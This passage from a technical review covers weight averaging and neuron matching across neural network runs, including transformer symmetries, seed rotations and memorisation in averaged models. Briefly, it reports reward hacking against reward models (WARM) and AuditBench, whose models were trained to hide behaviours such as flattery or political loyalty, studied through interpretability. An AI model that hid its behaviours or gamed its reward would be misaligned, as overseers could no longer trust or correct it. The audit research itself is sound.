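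### One permutation for a whole training run

Averaging several runs requires more than a good permutation for each pair. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues distinguish two claims that earlier work had conflated. Under weak linear connectivity, every pair of networks has some permutation that removes the barrier between them, but different pairs may need different permutations. Under strong linear connectivity, each network has a single permutation that connects it to all the others at once. They argue that the existing experiments supported only the weak claim.

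To test the strong claim, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, matched two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when they matched the two directly. Matching every run to one reference can therefore leave the other runs badly matched to each other. They conjecture that sufficiently wide networks would pass the test.

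Their more positive result is about training trajectories. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, found a permutation at the end of training, and applied it to every earlier checkpoint of one run. Without the permutation, the trained networks had an error barrier of about 70 percentage points. With it, the barrier between checkpoints from the same step was 3 to 8 points throughout training. These low barriers are informative mainly later in training, because an untrained network guesses at random and has almost no accuracy to lose.

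The same permutation also aligned other networks from the same two basins, including branches that split off from each run after about five passes through the data, and pruned versions in which most of the weights are zero. A researcher can therefore use one permutation to match neurons throughout two whole runs. Averaging the checkpoints of one run and then reordering the result gives the same network as reordering each checkpoint and then averaging, so it is easy to combine averaging over training with averaging across initialisations.

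Sharma and colleagues also show when weight matching fails. Permutations computed from checkpoints before about 80 passes through the data did not align those checkpoints, even though the permutation from the end of training aligned them. Weight matching depends on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights did not affect it, but deleting random ones did. As training progressed, it first matched neurons correctly in the layers nearest the input. It also failed on heavily pruned networks that the permutation from the full networks could align.

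Activation matching was usually more robust. With either method, failing to find a good permutation does not prove that none exists. In *Git Re-Basin*, matched fully connected networks became linearly connected only gradually during training. Some of the early barriers may therefore have come from the matching algorithm rather than the networks.

### More symmetries in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have symmetries that reordering neurons cannot undo. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its results to. Attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the weight changes that leave a transformer's outputs the same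 into four classes, each containing the one before it.

| Class | Permitted change | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder neurons | Feed-forward layers with smooth functions such as tanh |
| Semi-permutation | Also split a neuron into weighted parts | ReLU layers, attention heads |
| Orthogonal | Rotate or reflect the whole space | Residual stream |
| Invertible | Apply any reversible linear transformation | Linear maps inside an attention head |

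Splitting works for ReLU because ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1. The residual stream can rotate because the only nonlinear operation along it is normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size, and a rotation does not change that size. If every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream rotates to match, the outputs stay the same. (Some transformers also subtract the vector's mean, but the neighbouring weights can absorb that step.)

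An attention head's scores depend on its query and key weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix M and compensating in the other leaves that product unchanged. The two-weight network f(x) = abx has the same symmetry, since only the product ab matters. Theus and colleagues therefore match heads by comparing their query-key products instead of the separate matrices.

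They trained vision transformers with six layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four seeds. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models, with six layers and 512 dimensions, on a collection of books. The learned methods in the table start from weight matching and adjust the transformation to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint.

| Loss barrier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language models |
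|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned method removed the barrier between vision transformers only when it could rotate the residual stream. It was less successful with the language models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, their barrier of 0.41 multiplies perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) by about 1.5. There were only two language models, both tiny by current standards. Activation matching barely helped here, although Sharma and colleagues had found it the more robust method for image networks, so the choice between matching weights and matching activations needs testing for each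 architecture.

The learned method kept almost the same permutations as weight matching and mainly refined the rotation. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 free parameters. These parameters can't change what either network computes, and Theus and colleagues measured the barriers on separate test data, so the zero barrier is a real property of the two networks. However, the method searches for a low barrier, so finding one is weaker evidence that the networks were alike to begin with. The learned permutation may also suit only the pair of networks it was learned on. Theus and colleagues cite Ito and colleagues (2025), who argue that permutations from weight matching carry over to a third network better than learned ones do.

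### Are different seeds related by random rotations?

Theus and colleagues found that the rotation produced by weight matching looked largely arbitrary. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the residual streams of transformers trained from different seeds represent the same things in bases that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, McCann asks for scrutiny of the random-rotation claim in particular. Apparently, no one had published a reply or replication by October 2026.

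McCann tested two small models. The first is a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights that checks sequences of brackets. It was trained with five seeds that share input and output weights and five that share nothing. The second is the language model Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights, a 512-dimensional residual stream and nine independently trained versions. Nobody has run the test on a model with 10 billion weights or more.

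The experiments use sparse autoencoders, small networks that encode activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and then reconstruct the activations from those features. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed's activations and applied it to another's. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean activation. For Pythia, the mean scores at different points in the network ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. After McCann fitted the single rotation R that best mapped one seed's activations onto the other's for the same text, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

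This recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In McCann's control on the bracket task, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, only slightly below the 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from another seed. The score mostly reflects whether the activations vary in the right directions, so a rotation that aligned only those directions might do nearly as well.

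Comparing when each feature is active is a stricter test. In Pythia, the correlation between seeds rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. The features therefore agree somewhat, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

To show that the rotations are random, McCann first measured their distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves everything where it is. In d dimensions,

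‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

A random rotation has a trace near zero, which gives a distance of √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia. The mean over 56 fitted rotations was 31.99. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random rotations and detected no difference.

A transformation with no randomness can pass both tests. For example, moving every coordinate along by one place, with the last going to the front, has a trace of zero, a distance of exactly 32, and eigenvalues spaced evenly around the circle. McCann rules out such reorderings separately, because the nearest permutation to each fitted rotation was 29.6 away. A rough calculation gives about 29.9 for a random rotation, so the fitted ones may have a little structure. Together, the three tests make simple alternatives unlikely, but they do not establish that the rotations are uniformly random.

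There is a good theoretical reason to expect McCann's claim to be roughly true. If the random starting weights favour no direction in the residual stream, and training treats all directions alike, every rotated version of a trained network is equally likely. Real training only approximates this, because Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, adjusts each coordinate separately. If the claim holds, averaging the residual streams of k runs coordinate by coordinate shrinks whatever they share by a factor of about √k.

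Aligning the activations did not align the weights. Even after McCann combined rotation with reordering and rescaling for the bracket networks that shared input and output weights, the largest mean squared difference for any weight matrix was 0.26 to 0.30, against a target of 0.001. The effects of removing individual components were also only moderately correlated between networks (0.52 to 0.69). Two networks can therefore have similar residual streams after rotation and still be poor candidates for weight averaging.

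McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, before using them on a model trained from another seed. In Pythia, unrotated vectors changed the predictions of models from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the predictions of the model they came from. McCann calls this an inverted effect, but the measure gives only the size of the change, not its direction. The paper predicts that rotating the vectors would help but doesn't test this.

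Within one Pythia run, the rotation between step 3,000 and step 143,000 had a distance of 16.81. By the formula above, the coordinate directions kept an average cosine of 0.72 with their originals, compared with about zero between seeds. This result comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work.

### Agreement that matching creates

Matching pairs neurons by similarity, so the matched neurons will be somewhat similar even if the two networks are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated layers have 100 neurons each, and every neuron has 100 random incoming weights. The correlation between the weights of a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other is typically about 1/√100 = 0.1 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. But each neuron has 100 candidate partners, and the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average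 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected correlation with the best partner is therefore about 0.25. Requiring every neuron to have a different partner lowers this only slightly, to roughly 0.23.

The effect is worse when an analyst matches many networks to one reference. Suppose an analyst has ten unrelated layers of this kind and matches nine of them to the tenth. The nine then each correlate with the reference at 0.23, but with one another at only about 0.23² = 0.05. The average of all ten correlates with the reference at 0.72, compared with 0.32 without matching. With a hundred layers, the matched average's correlation with the reference rises to 0.93. An analyst could easily mistake this average for a pattern common to all the runs, when it is mostly a faint copy of the reference network.

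Chance agreement from matching also makes an average's entries larger. Averaging ten unrelated matrices gives entries 0.32 times the size of a single matrix's entries, or 0.42 times if the matrices are first matched to a reference. Comparing a matched average with the unmatched baseline of 0.32 would therefore suggest shared structure where there is none.

The remedy is to run the same procedure on networks that cannot share anything learned. One control matches untrained networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. Another takes the trained networks and shuffles each neuron's incoming weights, using a different shuffle for each neuron. This preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys their pattern. Shuffling whole neurons would not work, because the matching algorithm would put them back in order. Each control must also go through every later step, including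 averaging and interpretation, and only agreement beyond what it produces can count as learned.

The typical correlation of 0.4 in *REPAIR* is not directly comparable with 0.25 because activation matching needs a different baseline. With thousands of inputs, sampling noise is small, but two unrelated neurons may still correlate because, for example, both respond to bright images. Running untrained networks on the same images measures this effect. Pairing one network's activations with the other's on different images measures sampling noise alone.

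The untrained control has also overturned at least one interpretation in work that doesn't involve matching. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* re-examines a report that related concepts, such as kinds of animal, form regular geometric shapes in the output weights of the language model Gemma. The same shapes appeared with completely random weights, so training could not explain them.

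Loss barriers are less vulnerable to this problem than similarity scores, at least when the matching algorithm does not use the loss. A correlation of 0.23 between weights is far too weak to make the average of two unrelated networks work, so a near-zero barrier after weight matching shows that the networks are compatible, though they might still use different mechanisms. The problem is most serious for researchers who read patterns directly off averaged weights. They can check the matching on information it did not use, for instance by pairing neurons on their incoming weights alone and then comparing their outgoing weights. They can also repeat the analysis with a different reference network, since a pattern that changes with the reference is specific to that network rather than shared across the runs.

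## What an averaged network keeps and loses

A low loss barrier shows that the average of two networks performs about as well as they do, but not what else it has in common with them. Its response to each input might be close to the mean of theirs, or it might keep only some of what they learned.

### When averaging weights averages outputs

The simplest case is a group of networks that branch off from one checkpoint θ\* and then stay in a region where the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is constant. Each network's output is then

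f(x; θᵢ) = f(x; θ\*) + ∇f(x; θ\*)·(θᵢ − θ\*)

Averaging both sides of the formula over the networks gives the mean output on the left and the output of the mean weights on the right, so averaging the weights gives the same predictor as averaging the outputs. If the formula holds for all inputs near x, the two averages also have the same slope at x, and explaining the averaged network by its slope gives the mean of the individual networks' explanations. A response common to all k networks keeps its full strength in the average, while a response that only one of them learned falls to 1/k of its strength.

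Jeffares and colleagues use this case to explain why runs that split late in training average well. An ensemble usually does no worse than its members on average, so a weight average that makes the same predictions as the ensemble has no barrier. In their telescoping model, a trained network's output is its initial output plus the change at every training step, with each step approximated separately as linear. For a small three-layer network and small learning rates, this model was orders of magnitude more accurate than a single linear approximation around the starting weights. A network can therefore be far from linear over a whole run but nearly linear after a late split.

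The relevant gradients are those of the logits, because the conversion to probabilities is nonlinear. In ResNet-20, Jeffares and colleagues measured how much these gradients changed in each layer over the 390 batches after a split. The changes in the output layer tracked the barrier most closely. Pretraining on another image dataset lowered the barrier and reduced the gradient changes in the hidden and output layers, but the gradients of the batch-normalisation weights changed more than without pretraining.

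### Activations inside the average

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked at the hidden layers as well as the output. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who developed Extra-Merge.) They say that networks A and B have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer l and every α from 0 to 1, some positive number c satisfies

c · hₗ(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) = αhₗ(θ_A) + (1 − α)hₗ(θ_B)

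where hₗ stands for the layer's activations. The activations of the averaged network then point in the same direction as the mean of the sources' activations, though their overall size may differ.

To test this, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sides for each test image. It was close to 1 in nearly all layers whenever the networks were linearly connected, whether the pair shared the start of training or came from independent runs with matched neurons. The two sources' own activations clearly differed, so the agreement was not trivial. Agreement was much worse for independent runs without matching. The experiments covered only image classification, using fully connected networks, VGG-16 and ResNets on three datasets. The matched ResNets were 32 times wider than usual.

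Zhou and colleagues trace the property to two conditions. Let W be the weights into a layer and H the activations that arrive from the layer before. If the averaged network already has the mean activations in the earlier layer, the next layer receives

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(H_A + H_B) = ½(W_A H_A + W_B H_B) − ¼(W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B)

The first term on the right is the mean of what the two networks compute. The second is an error, which must be zero to meet the first condition, commutativity. In the network f(x) = abx with weights (1, 4) and (4, 1), W is b and H is ax, so the second term is −¼ × 3 × (−3x) = 2.25x. This is the difference between the averaged network's output, 6.25x, and the mean output, 4x.

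Commutativity requires only that the weight difference between the two networks, multiplied by their activation difference, is zero. Zhou and colleagues found that this product, the error, was negligible in linearly connected networks, even though the weights and activations often differed a lot. Their formula also gives a reason why matching neurons helps, since weight matching shrinks the weight difference and activation matching shrinks the activation difference.

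The second condition, weak additivity, is that applying ReLU to the mean input gives the mean of the two ReLU outputs. This fails for a neuron whose input is positive in one network and negative in the other. If the inputs are 3 and −1, ReLU of their mean is 1, but the mean of the ReLU outputs is 1.5. Corresponding neurons must therefore be active on largely the same examples. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two conditions together give layerwise linear feature connectivity with c = 1. Real networks meet the conditions only approximately, and c was usually close to 1.

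If the property holds at the output, the averaged network correctly labels every image that both original networks label correctly, because a label with the highest score in both networks also has the highest mean score. So if each original network has an error rate of at most 5%, the averaged network has an error rate of at most 10%.

A researcher who studies a hidden layer of such an average is in effect studying the mean of the source networks' representations, which can hide large differences between them. For example, an averaged neuron with an activation of 2 may come from two neurons that both have an activation of 2, or from one with 4 and one with 0, and the researcher can only tell which by examining the source networks.

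### Weights as averaged templates

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging*, propose a more visual interpretation. They train a linear classifier on CIFAR-100, whose images each consist of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier has a list of 3,072 weights for each label, and its score for a label is the sum of the products of weights and pixels. The list has the same shape as an image, so a researcher can display it as a picture, or template, of what raises the score. Averaging two classifiers averages their templates, and for every image

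½(W₁ + W₂)x = ½(W₁x + W₂x)

This is exact because the scores are linear in the weights. The averaged templates are also meaningful, because each row of weights belongs to the same label in both classifiers and each column to the same pixel. (One of the paper's illustrations combines rows for different labels, such as bicycle and bottle. The result shows how templates blend, but it is not a template for either label.)

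Even in linear classifiers, templates that look quite different can produce identical predictions. Adding the same picture to all 100 templates changes all the scores for an image by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

With a hidden layer, the equation no longer holds. Wang and colleagues point out that inputs of equal size and opposite sign cancel when averaged before ReLU, which can lose information that averaging the activations after ReLU would keep. In the extreme case of the two networks that compute |x| with their neurons swapped, the averaged templates are all zero. In deeper layers, the weights multiply the activations of other neurons instead of pixels, so a row of weights is no longer a picture. Reading the weights as templates can still be a useful approximation when the neurons correspond and layerwise linear feature connectivity holds, but both conditions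 need to be checked first.

Wang and colleagues also argue that averaging acts as regularisation because it makes the weights smaller. But averaging also shrinks unrelated random matrices, so smaller weights are not evidence that the average has kept what was useful in the original networks.

### Shared and unshared knowledge

The case for interpreting averages holds only if averaging keeps what the networks share and cancels what is accidental. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) test a version of this claim for weights. They propose that averaging preserves knowledge all the networks have and tends to destroy knowledge only one has. Their networks are fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model, so the neurons already correspond.

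In the main experiment, Zaman and colleagues trained BERT models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted special tokens into part of the training data and labelled that part by an artificial rule, or shortcut. One rule made the label depend on which of two tokens came first. They trained each model until it followed its rule in more than 95% of test cases.

The equal-weight average of two models with different rules stayed accurate on ordinary reviews but largely lost both rules. When two models shared one rule and each had another of its own, the average kept the shared rule with a small drop in accuracy and mostly lost the other two. An average of six models with six different rules scored close to chance on all six rules but did significantly better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on the combined data still learned most of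 the rules.

However, a network that scores at chance may still contain the rule. Suppose a special token adds 5 to the score of one label, while the wording of the review adds 3 to the score of the label that fits its sentiment. The shortcut test sets labels by the token alone, so the wording points to the wrong label about half the time. At full strength, the token always determines the prediction, and accuracy is 100%. At half strength, the token adds only 2.5, so the wording determines the prediction and accuracy falls to about 50%, even though the token still affects every score. Accuracy can therefore drop suddenly while the rule weakens gradually.

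Zaman and colleagues' experiment on memorised text avoids this problem because its measure is continuous. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on different sets of 3,000 news articles, with 1,000 articles common to every set. Their memorisation score compares how well a model predicts an article with how well the original GPT-2 does, and a lower score means more memorisation.

| Network | Score, articles in one set only | Score, articles in every set | Perplexity on new articles |
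|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| One fine-tuned copy, on its own set | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3 to 35.8 |
| Average of two copies | 0.48 | 0.23 | 31.6 |
| Average of three copies | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| Average of four copies | 0.76 | 0.24 | 30.2 |
| One model trained on three sets together | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

The averages forgot much of what only one copy had memorised and almost nothing of what all the copies had, but they retained some of the unshared articles. A fine-tuned copy scores about 1.5 on unseen articles, which is also the ratio of its perplexity on new articles to that of the original GPT-2. By the same ratio, the average of four copies should score about 1.28 on unseen articles. It scores 0.76 on the unshared training articles, far below that.

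These figures give a rough estimate of how much memorisation an averaged network keeps. We measure memorisation as the logarithm of the ratio between a network's expected score on unseen articles and its score on memorised ones, then divide the averaged network's value by a single copy's. For unshared articles, averages of two, three and four copies keep about 53%, 36% and 27% of the memorisation, close to the ½, ⅓ and ¼ expected if averaging simply diluted each copy's contribution. Averages of three copies trained for 5, 15 or 20 passes instead of 10 also keep 35% to 37%. For articles in every set, the averages keep 87% to 91%. We therefore don't need a special mechanism that selectively removes unshared knowledge to explain the GPT-2 results.

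Zaman and colleagues also suggest that an average's score on a given test broadly lies between the lowest and highest scores of its sources. Their results include exceptions in both directions. The GPT-2 averages predicted new articles better than any of their sources did. In a similar experiment with BERT, the averages did worse than every source, with perplexities of 6.17 to 6.68 compared with 5.98 for each source.

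Zaman and colleagues tested the effect on social bias with two BERT models that classified tweets. In one model's training data, men had written 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The other model's data had the same imbalance between young and old authors. Weighted averages of the two models reduced the age bias by 66% to 68% and the gender bias by 47% to 61%, depending on the measure, and lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. But the age and gender results come from two different averages, each weighted to minimise that one bias. The age-biased model made up 30% of one average and 40% of the other.

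The age-biased model had a 30% share of the average, which kept 32% to 34% of that model's bias. This again looks like dilution. The gender-biased model had a 60% share, but the average kept only 39% to 53% of its bias, less than dilution would suggest. A single model trained on the combined data was more accurate than the average and had less gender bias. Combining the datasets reduces the imbalance in the data from 80% to about 65%.

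To explain why averaging preserves shared knowledge, Zaman and colleagues compared which weights matter for each skill, judging by how sensitive the predictions were to each weight. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, two models' important weights overlapped by 0.77 to 0.81 for the ordinary task and by 0.68 to 0.69 for their different shortcuts. The difference fits their explanation, but it is modest. The ordinary task also used the same reviews for both models, while each shortcut had its own modified copies, so some of the difference may come from the inputs.

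### When rare features fade faster

Averaging weights can suppress rare features more than averaging outputs does when a feature passes through several layers. In the network f(x) = abx, suppose that a fraction p of runs learn a response to x and end with weights (a, b) = (1, 1), while the others end at (0, 0). The mean output is px, but the weight-averaged network has weights (p, p) and computes p²x. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another, the mean output responds 9 times as strongly to the common feature as to the rare one, while the weight-averaged network responds 81 times as strongly.

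This effect would be useful in a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training according to human preferences. The language model may learn to get high scores for bad answers by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their weights to reduce this risk. They argue that features specific to one run help a model memorise inconsistent labels, and that averaging favours features that recur across runs instead. The p² calculation shows how averaging could favour recurring features in a network with two layers of weights.

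A flaw that all the reward models share, such as a preference for long answers, has p = 1, so averaging does not reduce it, just as it does not reduce P-NET's wiring bias.

The calculation also assumes that each run stores the feature in the same weights. Unless the weights are matched first, averaging independent runs can destroy even what every network has learned, as it did with NeuroData's digit networks.

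### Does a low barrier prove a shared mechanism?

Two networks can have no barrier between them and still rely on entirely different evidence. For example, given two identical features, a network with weights (2, 0) uses only the first and one with weights (0, 2) uses only the second, but both fit the training data perfectly, as does every network on the line between them. More generally, the squared error of a linear model is convex in its weights, so two such models never have a barrier between them, whatever they have learned.

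In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define two networks as having similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave their outputs unchanged. So (2, 0) and (0, 2) have different mechanisms, because one ignores the second feature and the other ignores the first. Lubana and colleagues conclude that two networks that are not linearly connected use dissimilar mechanisms.

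The conclusion concerns networks with a high barrier. A low barrier does not prove that two networks share a mechanism. It would if the converse were true, and Zhou and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that networks with dissimilar mechanisms cannot be linearly connected. The two-feature example and Zaman and colleagues' review classifiers are both counterexamples. Along the path between two classifiers with different shortcuts, accuracy held on ordinary reviews but fell on reviews containing the special tokens. The barrier therefore depended on the test data, and testing only on ordinary reviews would not have revealed that the shortcuts differed.

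Two networks can also have a high barrier between them and still use the same mechanisms. For example, the weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) have a high barrier between them but ignore exactly the same changes to the input. Inferring different mechanisms from a high barrier is therefore reasonable only after ruling out weight symmetries.

Lubana and colleagues apply their result to fine-tuning and show that ordinary fine-tuning on a new dataset can leave a model still relying on spurious cues. Good accuracy on the new dataset therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using a cue. They also develop a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, that aims to change a chosen mechanism, and they analyse it on several synthetic datasets.

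Even identical behaviour on a targeted test can have different causes. Zaman and colleagues cite *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* by Juneja and colleagues (2023) for the point that models with similar losses can approach a task differently, and their own experiments give an example. One of their rules set the label by which of two special tokens was present. Another did the same, but only when a third token was also present. Models trained on either rule were perfect on reviews with the third token, because both rules give the same answer there. Partway between the two models' weights, accuracy dropped as one rule gave way to the other. Someone comparing the two models on that test alone would have concluded that they shared the skill.

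### Averaged models as training examples

In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) use weight averages to train an interpretation method rather than interpreting the averages themselves. The method builds on work by Goel and colleagues. It starts with many fine-tuned copies of one language model, called experts, each with a written description of what it learned. The method then adds a small set of weights, the introspector, to each expert in turn and trains only those weights until the combined model can answer questions such as "What task have you been finetuned on?" The trained introspector can then be added to a new expert from the same base model to find out what that expert has learned.

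Experts take time to produce, so the introspector sees relatively few of them and soon memorises their descriptions. WaXup creates more by averaging pairs:

θ̃ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ

The introspector then learns to describe the mixture. One version weights its loss on the first expert's description by λ and its loss on the second's by 1 − λ. In another, a language model combines the two descriptions into one. The name refers to MiXup, an older technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels.

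Boëlle and colleagues tested this on three collections of experts. In the first, each expert of the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 showed enthusiasm for some topic only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The original method's grade was already close to the maximum, so WaXup had little room to improve on it, but WaXup's advantage tended to grow when the test experts differed more from the training ones.

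The second collection covered 987 language tasks, such as translation and text classification. A language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. When the training experts had the simplest weight changes (rank 1) and the test experts had more complex ones (rank 16), the mean grade rose from 3.87 to between 4.17 and 4.19. Each result is an average over ten introspectors. The test tasks had also appeared in training, but with different experts and data.

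The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Qwen3-14B. Their makers had trained them to have concerning behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty, and then not to admit them. WaXup raised the share of answers that identified the behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative improvement of 31%. This implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%, so most answers still did not identify it. In the most difficult of the four groups, the gain was only 0.36 points.

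Other ways of varying the experts helped less. Adding random noise to their weight changes had almost no effect or slightly worsened the results, and scaling the changes up or down by as much as 30% helped only a little. Boëlle and colleagues take this as first evidence that WaXup benefits from the linear structure between fine-tuned models, as well as from more varied examples.

They also assume that a merged expert keeps both behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with Zaman and colleagues' finding that averages mostly lose unshared shortcuts. The conflict is small in the first two tests, where λ came from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so one expert had a share of at least 90% in about half to two thirds of the mixtures. The training loss also gave the minor expert's description a correspondingly small weight. On AuditBench, however, every merged pair had equal shares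 and was described as having both behaviours in full.

Better results on AuditBench do not show that both behaviours survive the merger, because the introspector works directly with the merged weights, which still contain half of each expert's weight changes. It could learn to detect a behaviour that has become too weak to appear in the merged model's own answers. Running each merged model without the introspector, on prompts that trigger the two original behaviours, would show whether the combined descriptions match its behaviour.

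## Averages that do not depend on neuron order

Researchers need to match neurons across independent runs only if they want to average the weights themselves. Some quantities computed from the weights do not depend on neuron order, so researchers can average them without matching. The average is often not a network, but it can still describe what the runs have in common.

### Products of layers

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them, so that its output is W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. Both matrices change, but their product does not:

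W₂Q⁻¹ · QW₁ = W₂W₁

Reordering the hidden neurons is the special case in which Q is a permutation matrix. In the one-neuron network f(x) = abx, Q is a single number, and Q = 4 turns the weights (1, 4) into (4, 1). Both pairs have the product 4, so averaging the products preserves the function, whereas averaging the weights gives (2.5, 2.5), whose product is 6.25. For linear networks, averaging the products is the same as averaging the outputs.

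Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out what such a network learns when it has to predict the properties of an item, for example that a canary can fly. They split the correlations between items and properties into modes. One mode separates animals from plants and links that distinction to properties such as moving or having roots. If the starting weights are small and random, the weights during training are

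W₁ = Q√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Q⁻¹

The columns of V describe the items in each mode, the columns of U describe the properties, and the diagonal matrix A shows how strongly the network has learned each mode so far. The product is UAVᵀ, which depends on the data and the stage of training. Q is arbitrary and can differ from run to run. If the Qs of different runs are unrelated, they largely cancel in the mean of W₁, along with what the runs learned about the items.

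Saxe and colleagues add that small starting weights make Q close to a rotation (here and below, rotations include reflections). The one-neuron network shows why, because gradient descent with very small steps changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, which keeps a² − b² constant. A run that starts near zero therefore ends with a² ≈ b², at either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The weights (1, 4) have a² − b² = −15, so they can only come from a run with large starting weights.

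The distinction matters because some popular quantities are unaffected by rotations but not by every invertible Q.

| Quantity | Runs at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | Runs at (1, 4) and (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First weight, a | 2 and −2 | 1 and 4 |
| Singular value of the first layer | 2 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Similarity of the inputs 1 and 2 in the hidden layer | 8 and 8 | 2 and 32 |
| Product ab | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

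The similarity in the third row is the dot product of the activations the two inputs produce, here a × 2a. A similarity matrix contains this number for every pair of inputs. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare brains, where neurons in one have no obvious counterparts in another. According to Saxe and colleagues, studies have found similar matrices in different people, and even in people and monkeys.

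### What survives a nonlinear function

Similarity matrices remain useful when the hidden neurons are nonlinear. For example, the two ReLU networks that compute |x| have the same neurons in swapped order. In one, the input 1 produces the activations (1, 0) and the input −1 produces (0, 1), while in the other these are reversed. In both networks, each input has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other input, so the mean similarity matrix is correct for both. Averaging the activations before computing similarities gives (½, ½) for both inputs, which makes the inputs look identical.

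The product of the two layers still does not depend on neuron order, but with ReLU between them it no longer gives the network's output, so it is not useful here. For both networks, multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0.

ReLU preserves one other symmetry of the linear network. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights still leaves the function unchanged, but changes the similarity matrix and the singular values. A researcher who compares either of these across runs has to fix the scale first, for example by giving every neuron incoming weights of the same total size.

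Singular values discard the most information of the three. They show how much a layer stretches its inputs but not which inputs it stretches, so the layers of the ten physics-informed networks could respond to entirely different patterns despite having similar singular values.

### A brain decoder trained 100 times

Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2018) faced the two-layer problem with real data in *Extracting Universal Representations of Cognition across Brain-Imaging Studies*. They trained a model to identify what a person had been doing, such as looking at faces or solving a calculation, from a map of their brain activity. The data were 40,000 maps from 35 studies, with 545 possible labels.

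The model is a linear network with three layers of weights. The first layer, D, is fixed during training and summarises a map by its activity in 512 brain networks that the researchers had already found in people at rest. They later removed the networks outside the brain's grey matter, leaving 465. The second layer, L, reduces this summary to 128 features shared by all the studies. The third layer has a separate matrix Uʲ for each study j, which turns the features into scores for that study's labels. The classifier for study j is the product UʲLD.

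Mensch and colleagues wanted to interpret the rows of L as brain networks that matter for cognition. But for any invertible M, replacing L by ML and every Uʲ by UʲM⁻¹ leaves all the classifiers unchanged, so the rows have no meaning on their own. Only their span, the set of all linear combinations of the rows, is fixed. Training with dropout did not make the rows meaningful in practice, although the random noise it adds should favour some choices of M over others.

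To test whether the span was stable, they trained the model 100 times and stacked the 100 copies of L into a matrix with 12,800 rows. If every run had the same span, 128 components would reproduce the whole stack. The first 128 components accounted for 98% of its variance when only the order of the data differed between runs, and 96% when the starting weights differed too.

These figures are far above chance. By a rough calculation, 128 components would account for only about a third of the variance if the rows were random and unrelated. But that baseline is easy to beat, because all the runs used the same brain maps, and some patterns are strong in almost any brain map. Training on shuffled labels, the control that revealed P-NET's wiring bias, would show how much of the common span comes from the maps alone. Variance also depends mostly on the large directions, so the runs could still differ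 in the small ones.

Mensch and colleagues then built one readable model from the 100 runs:

1. For each study, they averaged the products UʲL over the runs.
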